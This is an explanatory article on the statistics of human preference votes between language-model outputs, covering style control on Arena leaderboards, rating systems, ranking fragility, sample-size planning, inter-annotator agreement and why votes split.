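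The fit can separate the effect of style from the strength of the models because the same model sometimes writes the longer output of a pair and sometimes the shorter. If it wins more often when its output is longer, the fit attributes part of its success to length. If the length coefficient is 0.3 and A always writes twice as much as B, the length term gives A an advantage of 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.1, or about 17 points. If voters divide evenly between the two, style control therefore puts B about 17 points ahead.

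Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and formatting much less. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with OpenAI's best model for first place.

The correction can go too far. An output may be long because it contains the reasoning that a difficult question needs, and the regression will then attribute to length some of what voters liked about the content. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hope to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. They also admit that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. For example, someone who asks for a quick answer and gets six headings can legitimately object to the style.

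Other terms can be added to the equation just as easily. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and the emotional tone of the output, from very negative to very positive. Arena corrects for the left-hand position and for replies from the same company in the same way. Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time in its own Bradley–Terry ranking. In August 2025 Arena found that style had a different effect in web search than in ordinary chat, and went back to plain Bradley–Terry scores for the search leaderboard while it studied the question. On leaderboards with style control, a predicted win rate applies to outputs of similar length and formatting, so the actual votes between a terse model and a wordy one can be quite different.

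### Would another rating system do better?

The same votes can produce different rankings under different systems. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2024) compared four: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by also tracking how reliable each rating is. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually to the winner of a comparison, and the models with the most visits rank highest.

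The team used two datasets, one with 244,978 Arena comparisons among 57 models and the other, SLAM, with 2,858 comparisons among 11 models. Each model had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons in the Arena data, and a nearly equal number in SLAM. For the first test, the team took groups of three models in which one beat a second and the second beat a third, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. For the second, they fitted each system to three quarters of the data, predicted the rest, and measured how good the predictions were with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1.

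| | Order kept, Arena | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On SLAM, the choice of rating system made almost no difference to the predictions, and all four rankings closely matched a plain ranking by win rate. When the numbers of comparisons are equal, ranking by win rate does nearly as well as the more sophisticated methods. On the uneven Arena data, Bradley–Terry was best at keeping the order, and Elo was best at predicting results. Daynauth and colleagues think Bradley–Terry overestimates dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and they found that reweighting the votes hardly helped.

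The prediction scores are difficult to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses in this data, so always predicting a win for it would give an F1 score of 0.86. Daynauth and colleagues report 0.95 for Elo and 0.96 for Glicko on this model. A method that uses only the identities of the two competing models shouldn't be able to predict single votes that well, so the scores presumably refer to something coarser, such as which model won the majority of votes in each pairing. They are therefore weak evidence against Bradley–Terry for estimating win probabilities.

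Elo also proved very sensitive to the choice of $k$, a setting Bradley–Terry doesn't have. In its summary of the research, Michigan Engineering recommends Glicko as the most consistent system when the numbers of comparisons are uneven, and warns that Bradley–Terry can make a new model look stronger than it is. That warning is relevant when a model with 4,255 votes leads one with 28,856. But Glicko kept the order of the Arena results less often than Bradley–Terry or Elo did, so the choice of system depends on which property matters more. No rating system can represent circular majorities, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

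### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two specific votes (0.003%) replaced one version of GPT-4 Turbo with another in first place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

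Testing every possible combination of votes to remove would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues calculate how much the gap between two models' scores would change if each vote counted slightly less. They remove the votes with the most influence, then refit the scores from scratch to check whether the models' order has changed. They start with the closest pair of models and stop at the first reversal, which took under three minutes for about 50,000 votes on a personal computer. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the method can miss some because the calculated effect of each vote is approximate.

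The most influential votes tend to be upsets. For a model with a given set of votes, removing one of them changes its score by roughly

$$\Delta R\;\approx\;-174\,\frac{S-p}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

points, where $S$ and $p$ are the outcome and predicted probability of that vote and the sum runs over all the model's votes. (The 174 converts Bradley–Terry scores into Elo points.) A loss that the scores had given a 10% chance counts almost twice as much as a loss in an even match. The two votes that Huang and colleagues found were of this kind. In both, the second-placed GPT-4 Turbo had lost to a far weaker model, once to the model in 43rd place and once to the one in 45th. They showed the outputs to GPT-5.1, which judged both votes atypical of what users would prefer. That doesn't make them mistakes, because the two visitors may simply have wanted something unusual.

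The formula also shows why two votes were enough. If a model has 5,000 votes and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.2, each such upset lowers its score by about 0.16 points. Two upsets can therefore reverse a lead of about 0.3 points, which changes the predicted win rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo were thus already practically tied. Huang and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on the gap between the scores.

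They ran the same test on other collections of votes and, for comparison, on basketball results:

| Data | Judges | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
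| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with follow-ups, is much more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because experts did the judging and the questions were designed to separate the models. Expert judging can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was nearly as robust with an LLM judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, may have been further apart. A close contest between the top two is enough to make first place fragile, even without careless or inconsistent voters. In basketball, where the winner of each game is undisputed, removing 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team.

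The percentages exaggerate the difference between large and small leaderboards, because most votes on a large one don't involve the top models. By the formula above, removing about 85 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins in even matches would erase its 7-point lead over Argon. Those wins are 2% of the votes in Carbon's matches, but less than 0.001% of the roughly 9.2 million votes behind the text leaderboard.

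Removing votes at random would almost never remove the few that matter, so the test doesn't contradict the confidence intervals. The test is a useful check when a ranking has consequences. Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model was alone in first place, even after accounting for confidence intervals, but no longer was after they removed a small share of the votes. People can also manipulate a close ranking with few votes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million were enough to change Arena's top ranks significantly.

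They suggest filtering out prompts that reveal little about the models, checking the annotations more closely and asking voters how confident they are. Confidence would be easy to include, since the fit already gives votes different weights. The vote of a tenant who hesitated for a minute over the two messages to the landlord would then count for less than the vote of a tenant who would never send the friendly message.

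## How many votes does it take to tell a real split from chance?

Ten tenants compare the two messages to the landlord, and seven choose the firm one. Another ten might have split five to five, so this vote doesn't establish that tenants in general prefer firmness. An evaluator wants to know the true share, meaning the fraction who would choose the firm message if every possible voter took part, and ten votes give only a rough estimate of it.

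To see how rough, treat each vote as the toss of a coin that lands on the firm message with a probability equal to the true share $p$. The chance that exactly $x$ of $n$ voters choose that message is then

$$P(x)=\binom{n}{x}\,p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

If people are evenly divided between two outputs, a sample of ten voters will split exactly 5–5 only 25% of the time, and 7–3 or more lopsidedly 34% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. By that standard, ten votes show a real preference only if they split 9–1 or 10–0. Even an output that 80% of people prefer will win by that much only 38% of the time.

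Five voters cannot establish a winner, even unanimously, because five fair coins all land the same way one time in sixteen. *LLMFAO* had five voters for each of its 2,139 pairs. If every pair had been evenly matched and nobody had declared a tie, about 134 pairs would still have produced a unanimous vote.

A confidence interval shows which true shares are compatible with a result. For small votes, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the Wilson interval. If $x$ of $n$ voters choose an output, and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

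$$\frac{x+\tfrac12 z^2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{x(n-x)/n+\tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2}$$

The 95% Wilson interval for a 5–5 vote runs from 24% to 76%, so three quarters of all possible voters might prefer one of the two outputs. It runs from 40% to 89% for 7–3, and from 72% to 100% for 10–0. The textbook formula, $\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ with the observed vote share $\hat p=x/n$, gives a 10–0 vote a margin of error of zero, even though ten votes can't prove that nobody prefers the other output. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than Wilson's, at 19% to 81% for a 5–5 vote. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both intervals.

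### Planning the number of votes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximate formula for the number of decisive votes needed:

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance of the true share from 50%, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of finding a winner when there is none, and $\beta$ is the accepted risk of missing a real one. The $z$ values come from the bell curve. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

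| True division | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting it | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 22 | 29 |
| 70–30 | 49 | 66 |
| 60–40 | 196 | 263 |
| 55–45 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52–48 | 4,900 | 6,600 |

Detecting a split half as far from 50% takes four times as many votes. The same numbers apply when two models are compared on many prompts with one voter each. The formula in the previous section predicted that Gemini 4 Carbon would win 51.0% of its comparisons with Gemini 4 Argon. Confirming that lead from head-to-head votes alone would take about 20,000 votes.

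Most comparisons need fewer votes than that. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes each, Lee found a median split of 82–18, which takes 26 votes to detect with 90% power. Six pairs were closer than 60–40, and these typically needed about 500 votes. Splits closer than 60–40 were more common for code, where they made up 41% of comparisons.

Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the observed share into the formula. In one example, a pilot of 50 votes gives 56%, which implies that about 730 votes are needed. But the 95% interval runs from 42% to 69%, so the number actually needed could be 75 or many thousands. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and plan the number of votes around that.

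All these figures assume that voters are independent. People who arrive through the same newsletter may share a taste, so their votes are more alike than those of strangers. If the correlation between any two votes is $\rho$, the variance of the vote share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

As the number of votes $n$ grows, the variance of the vote share levels off at $\rho\,p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between votes and $p$ is the probability that a vote favors a given output. With a correlation of 0.01, a million votes estimate $p$ no more precisely than 100 independent ones.

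### Twenty prompts at once

An evaluator who collects ten votes on each of 20 prompts will see some lopsided results and some even ones, and may want to sort the prompts accordingly. The table shows what to expect, on average, in two very different situations. In both, each model has a 50% win rate, and the table counts a split the same way whichever model it favors.

| Result | Prompts, if all 20 are truly 50–50 | Prompts, if ten are truly 80–20 and ten 20–80 |
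|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 6–4 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| 7–3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 8–2 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 9–1 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 10–0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

If all 20 prompts are truly even, about seven will split 7–3 or wider, and there is a 35% chance that at least one will reach 9–1. Testing each prompt separately therefore often produces a false winner. One way to check apparent winners is to have ten new voters repeat those comparisons. On a truly even prompt, the same output gets seven or more votes again only 17% of the time, compared with 88% if 80% of voters actually prefer it.

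Another check uses all the prompts together and asks whether the results vary more than chance would make them. The statistic is the binomial index of dispersion, which Hoel (1947), in *Discriminating Between Binomial Distributions*, already called familiar:

$$D=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}{\bar x\,(1-\bar x/n)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of votes for model A on prompt $i$, $\bar x$ is the average over all prompts, and $n$ is the number of voters per prompt. If all 20 prompts have the same true share, $D$ is about 19 on average and exceeds 30.1 only 5% of the time.

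If five prompts split 5–5, eight split 6–4, five split 7–3 and two split 8–2, with 100 votes for each model in total, the squared deviations add up to 46, so $D=46/2.5=18.4$. This spread is about what chance would give, even though seven prompts appear to have a winner. Rounding the last column of the table to whole prompts gives $D=202/2.5=80.8$, which chance can't plausibly explain.

A low $D$ is consistent with every prompt having the same true share, even if that share isn't 50%. If every prompt had a true share of 70%, $D$ would also stay near 19, and the lead would show up in the overall win rate. The test can also miss real variation. With 20 prompts and ten voters each, it reliably detects variation only if the true shares have a standard deviation of roughly 18 percentage points or more.

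### How much do the prompts vary?

The beta-binomial model estimates the size of the variation. It assumes that each prompt has its own true share, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Voters then toss that prompt's coin. The average share is $\mu=a/(a+b)$, and the number of votes for model A on a prompt has the variance

$$n\mu(1-\mu)\,\big[1+(n-1)\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

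$\gamma$ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. If it is zero, all prompts have the same underlying vote probabilities. The model fits naturally with the dispersion test because Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, showed that the best test against this model is closely related to the variance test.

In the example with $D=80.8$, the results vary $80.8/19\approx4.25$ times as much as chance predicts, so $\gamma$ is about $(4.25-1)/9=0.36$. The first section's example of prompts that go 8–2 and 2–8 gives the same value, since differences between prompts made up 0.09 of a total variance of 0.25. But dividing the variances this way works only with true shares. With observed shares from ten voters, chance makes a tenth of the variance look like differences between prompts even if there are none.

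*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same model to votes among a language model's own answers and gives the conversion $a=\mu(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ and $b=(1-\mu)(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. In the example, both come to 0.89. The resulting curve has the right amount of variation but the wrong shape. It is nearly flat, as if true shares of 10%, 50% and 90% were about equally common, although every prompt in the example has a true share of 20% or 80%.

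Small variation takes a lot of data to detect. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) fits the model to the number of girls in families and finds that the chance of a girl varies between families with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Detecting that much variation between prompts would take roughly a thousand prompts with ten voters each.

A fitted model also improves the estimate for each prompt. If a response wins $x$ of $n$ votes, its estimated true share is $(x+a)/(n+a+b)$. If the prompts hardly vary, say with $a=b=20$, the estimate for a 7–3 vote is only 54%. With $a=b=0.89$, it is 67%. *VPO* (2024), a method for training language models on preference votes, gives estimates that match $a=b=1$. This lowers the estimate for a 14–9 vote only from 61% to 60%, but lowers the estimate for a single vote from 100% to 67%.

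Ignoring variation between prompts leads to false alarms. *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate* cites a simulation by Ennis and Bi of 10,000 data sets with this kind of variation. A test that treated the data as coin tosses raised a false alarm 44% of the time instead of 5%. If the 20 prompts in the example are a sample of what users ask, their 200 votes estimate the models' win rate only as precisely as one vote on each of 47 different prompts would.

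Using more prompts with fewer voters on each, as Arena does, is therefore a better way to estimate a win rate. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found the same in simulations that scored models by their wins. When the measure was average error, however, extra ratings per item helped more, and even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita and Welty, 2026) reports that evaluators often collect only three to five ratings per item, and often don't record which ratings came from the same person. Without those records, readers can't tell whether the same ten people voted on all 20 prompts, in which case their shared tastes would affect every result.

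Lee found that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-bench, and concluded that carefully chosen prompts reduce this variation. But because hardly any Arena prompt had a second vote, the analysis treats the variance within each Arena prompt as zero and counts disagreement between voters as variation between prompts. This makes the comparison with MT-bench unreliable.

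### Showing that a vote is even

If a vote has no significant winner, the outputs may be equally popular, or there may have been too few voters to detect a difference. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. Before the vote, the evaluator states which true shares count as practically even, for example 40% to 60%. The evaluator claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the true share lies within that range. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the range.

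If the true split is exactly even, about 210 votes give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when anything from 40% to 60% counts as practically even. Narrowing that range to 45% to 55% raises the number needed to about 850. A 5–5 split among ten voters gives a 90% interval of 27% to 73%, so it could establish equivalence only if the range were at least that wide. The evaluator has to set the range before seeing the votes, because afterward it is always possible to choose one wide enough.

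Food companies use a one-sided similarity test to check whether people can taste a change in a recipe. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives an example with 100 answers, in which guessing gives 50% correct and any true rate below two thirds counts as similar. The test shows similarity if at most 58 answers are correct. The recipe passes 95.6% of the time if nobody can taste the difference, but only 37.7% of the time if the true rate of correct answers is 60%, which is still within the limit. An evaluator who expects a nearly even vote therefore needs many more voters than one who expects a perfectly even vote.

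A lead can also be real but negligible. If 5,200 of 10,000 voters choose A, the 95% interval for A's share runs from 51% to 53%. A's lead is statistically significant, but the vote is still practically even by the 40–60 standard.

### Measuring agreement

Studies with several voters per prompt often summarise their agreement in a single number. The plain percentage of matching votes is misleading, because two people who click at random between two outputs agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, for two voters, corrects for this:

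$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the fraction of prompts on which the two voters agree. The chance level $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each voter kept the same numbers of A and B votes but spread them over the prompts at random. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of voters and with missing votes. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, such as "A is much better" against "B is much better":

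$$\alpha_K=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two votes on the same prompt, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two votes picked from anywhere in the data. Alpha is 0.00 for the 20 prompts that looked like chance and 0.34 for the prompts with $D=80.8$. The second value is close to the $\gamma$ of 0.36 because alpha and $\gamma$ measure nearly the same thing when votes are between two outputs.

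Both coefficients depend on how often each model wins. If two voters agree on 80 of 100 prompts and each chooses A on 50, kappa is 0.60. If they still agree on 80 but each chooses A on 90, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is −0.11. Either coefficient can therefore be low even when nearly everyone prefers the same model.

Alpha also doesn't distinguish careless voting from firm but opposite tastes. If half the voters always choose the shorter output and half the longer, alpha is about zero, just as it is if everyone clicks at random. Computing kappa for each pair of voters would reveal the two groups, since kappa is 1 for two voters in the same group and about −1 for two in opposite groups (if A is the shorter output half the time).

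Poor agreement between individuals doesn't make the overall result unreliable. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of language models that draw, cites an earlier collection in which 50 people rated 11,075 drawings. Two people's ratings of a drawing's creativity had a correlation of only 0.39, but the average of eight people's ratings had a reliability of 0.84. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

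$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the correlation between two single ratings. An even vote among a thousand people is likewise a precise result, although the voters disagree as much as they can.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also reports how many items had perfect agreement among five annotators, how many had a majority and how many had a most common score. These counts show more about how disagreement is distributed than kappa alone does. But in a forced choice between two outputs, five voters always produce a majority, so only its size is informative.

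### Votes among three outputs

Some evaluators show voters three or more outputs at once and ask for the best. A chance lead is then even easier to mistake for a real preference. If ten voters choose among three equally popular outputs, one output gets at least half the votes 63% of the time.

A larger vote reduces that problem but not vote-splitting, in which similar outputs divide their supporters. Suppose 100 voters rank outputs A, B and C as follows:

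| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A leads on first choices with 40 votes, ahead of B with 35 and C with 25. But 60 of the 100 voters put A last, so A loses 60–40 to either of the others in a two-way vote. C beats A 60–40 and B 65–35, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. Yet C has the fewest first choices. A came first only because B and C divided the voters who disliked it. (Some votes have no Condorcet winner, because the majorities can run in a circle.)

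In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), 107 people each chose one output from several training methods. A method called COALA received 39.1% of the choices on one dataset, with a 95% interval of 29.9% to 48.3%. The interval measures the precision of COALA's share, but these first choices alone can't show whether COALA would beat each rival in a two-way vote. To find out, an evaluator has to ask for full rankings or hold a separate vote on each pair.

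An informal newsletter poll illustrates both problems. In *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (2026), readers chose the best of three outputs, identified only by letter, in each of eight rounds. Claude won four rounds, Gemini three and ChatGPT one. The number of voters fell from 134 in the first round to 111 in the last, so the later rounds reflect the preferences of those who stayed. Everyone saw the outputs in the same order, and many readers wrongly assumed that each letter always stood for the same model.

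Gemini won its rounds by 3 to 11 points. In a three-way vote of this size, the margin of error for the gap between the top two is at least 14 points, so chance could explain all three wins. Claude won its rounds by 35 points or more, so with three outputs it must have had at least 57% of the votes each time. ChatGPT won its round with 53%. An output with a majority of first choices beats each of the others head to head, so vote-splitting can't explain the five wins by Claude and ChatGPT. It could explain Gemini's wins if Gemini got less than half the votes.

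## Why does one prompt give a clear winner and another an even split?

Suppose a thousand tenants are shown the two messages to the landlord and 520 choose the firm one. That is enough votes to be confident that tenants in general are close to evenly divided, but the count doesn't show why. Most may hardly care which message they send, half may want to be firm and half friendly, or many may have clicked without reading. Asking each tenant what tone they want would help the company only if tenants want different things.

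### Gap and variation

Suppose that each voter puts a value on output A and a value on output B and votes for the higher one. Write $d$ for the difference between the two values in one voter's eyes. The average of $d$ over all possible voters is the quality gap $g$, and its standard deviation is the taste variation $v$. If the differences follow a bell curve, A's vote share is

$$\text{share of A}=P(d>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{v}\right)$$

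where $\Phi(x)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. This is close to Thurstone's theory of 1927, but here the scatter comes from differences between people, and its size can change from one prompt to the next.

In the table, a difference of 1 is large enough that a voter would be annoyed to get the other output.

| | Gap | Variation | A's vote share | Voters who prefer A by more than 1 | Voters who prefer B by more than 1 |
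|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 1 | 0.5 | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Near-indifference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 58% | 4% | 1% |
| Opposed tastes | 1 | 5 | 58% | 50% | 34% |

Near-indifference and opposed tastes give the same 58% vote share because the share depends only on the gap divided by the variation. If voters are nearly indifferent, 95% of them would be content with either output, compared with only about 16% if their tastes are opposed. More votes would estimate the 58% more precisely but couldn't distinguish the two cases. For A to get 90% of the votes, the gap must be 1.28 times the variation, however large or small both are.

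The bell curve is a simplification. If six voters slightly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, A wins the vote even though the average difference favours B.

Asking voters how strongly they feel can help show whether an even split comes from near-indifference or disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected strong and weak preferences on outputs for 50 open-ended prompts, with ten pairs of outputs per prompt and 25 people judging each pair. On some pairs, nearly the same number of people chose each available answer, including strong preferences in both directions, so near-indifference can't explain those splits.

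A tie button also helps show why votes split. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of outputs from six models. When two of them disagreed, 63% of the time one had called a tie and the other had chosen an output. When both chose an output, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Most of the disagreement on those pairs was therefore about whether the difference mattered, rather than which output was better.

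### What annotators disagree about

For MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets with several annotators per pair, Zhang and colleagues counted preferences as diverging if annotators disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This excludes pairs on which nobody cared much, so the rates of 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are not simply counts of near-indifference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides considered their preferred output significantly better.

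The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Several causes can apply to one pair, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reasonable reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
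| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to hold back because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
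| Two refusals | How to turn the user down | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Votes can split when a prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer the user wants. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one output used 356 words while the other used 53. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database server). One output introduced itself as a database and listed its strengths, while the other showed a command prompt ready for input. Both are defensible, and one more sentence in the prompt would have made clear which the user wanted.

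Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most of the disagreement and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of it. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from small samples. A figure of 20% could be off by six points with 150 pairs and by eleven points with 50. The percentages also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, which helps explain why refusals matter there but hardly at all in HelpSteer2.

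A more serious problem is that any two outputs differ in length and format, so a reader looking for a reason annotators disagreed will nearly always find one. The researchers labelled only the pairs on which annotators disagreed, so it is hard to know whether large differences in length are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which annotators agreed.

A second result from the same paper supports the idea that variation is a property of its own. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to give each output an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ across annotators. For two outputs, the difference then has

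$$g=\mu_A-\mu_B,\qquad v^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ measures how far annotators who like one output also like the other. Ordinary reward models predict only one value per output. On MultiPref, an ordinary model's predicted gap was useless for spotting pairs on which annotators were strongly divided. It scored 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model with a spread scored 0.62, and was just as good at predicting which output annotators preferred. That is still a weak predictor, but it recovers from the text alone some information that the gap doesn't contain.

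### Careless votes and changes of mind

The rate of disagreement doesn't rule out carelessness. If all four annotators of a MultiPref pair prefer the same output, but each clicks on the wrong one 10% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on 34% of such pairs, not far from the observed 39%.

Careless voting is a poor explanation for an even split in a large vote. If one voter in six clicks at random, an output that would have won 98% of the votes still wins 90%. For its share to fall to 58%, five voters in six would have to click at random.

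The best way to find out why a vote split is to have the same people vote again. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved that single anonymous votes in a forced choice can't show where disagreement comes from, however many there are. A 50–50 result fits each of the following situations equally well.

| Situation | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier vote | Ties, if voters may declare them |
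|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | None |
| Half always want A, half always want B | 50% | 0% | None |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | All |

Repeat votes identify lasting differences in taste, and a tie button identifies people with no preference. It takes both to tell all three situations apart. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person's two votes disagree, then

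$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement. With votes for A counted as +1 and votes for B as −1, it is the variance between people's long-run averages. A one-sided result is ambiguous too. A 70–30 vote fits $\tau=0$, where everyone picks A seven times in ten, and it fits $\tau=0.84$, where 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B.

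The proof assumes that the second vote is independent of the first, given the person's tastes. If someone remembers their first vote and repeats it, their preference will seem firmer than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated votes.

Studies that repeat real votes on model outputs are rare and small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to stored facts about the person and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

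When the ten people voted a second time, they preferred the same output in 68% of the pairs. They did so in 74% of the 46 pairs where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the 68% is 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people voted. In some of the other 32% of pairs, they may have called the outputs about the same the second time rather than switching sides.

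Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every dissenting vote as a firm taste. On an evenly split prompt, two strangers disagree half the time. If people also changed their own votes on such a prompt 32% of the time when asked again three days later, that inconsistency would account for nearly two thirds of the disagreement, and lasting differences in taste would account for the rest.

If a voter's impression also varies from one occasion to the next, with standard deviation $e$, the vote share becomes $\Phi\big(g/\sqrt{v^2+e^2}\big)$. Wavering pulls results towards an even split, as taste variation does. It matters most when the gap is small, which agrees with the direction of the result for slight and strong preferences.

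Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that people can also lose track of what they chose. Fifty participants picked the better of two outputs, then explained their choice on a separate page that showed only one output, so they couldn't compare the two. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected output as if it were the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the output they had rejected. This doesn't make their original votes random, since a person can have a real preference and forget which text it was for. But an evaluator who asks voters for their reasons afterwards can't rely on their answers as a record of why they voted as they did.

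Excluding a few bad voters would probably not remove the instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people rated the harmfulness of similar items. Most people were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators. Comparisons of outputs may behave differently from these harm ratings.

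*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators some pairs twice as a routine check on their work. An annotator with unusual but consistent preferences would pass this check but might fail Arena's published test for suspicious voters.

### Seeing the same differences, wanting different things

Two attentive tenants can disagree about the messages to the landlord because one finds the right-hand message rude and the other finds it polite. They may also agree that one message is firmer and the other friendlier, but disagree about whether firmness or friendliness matters more. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of disagreement perception and the second prioritisation.

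Most of the study concerns LLM judges, but seven people also rated 23 cases. The LLM judges had disagreed about 21 of these, and the other two were controls. For each case, the raters said which output was better overall and which had more of two or three named qualities, such as humour or conciseness.

| | Same answer on the qualities | Same answer on the better output |
|---|---|---|
| 21 disputed cases | 92.8% (942 of 1,015 comparisons between raters) | 57.6% (204 of 354) |
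| 2 controls | 84.7% | 100% |

On the disputed cases, the raters agreed on the better output only slightly more often than chance. Their near-unanimous answers about the qualities show that they were reading the outputs carefully. Even when two raters chose different winners, they agreed about the qualities 89.9% of the time. In the two control cases, the raters agreed fully on the winner and slightly less on the qualities.

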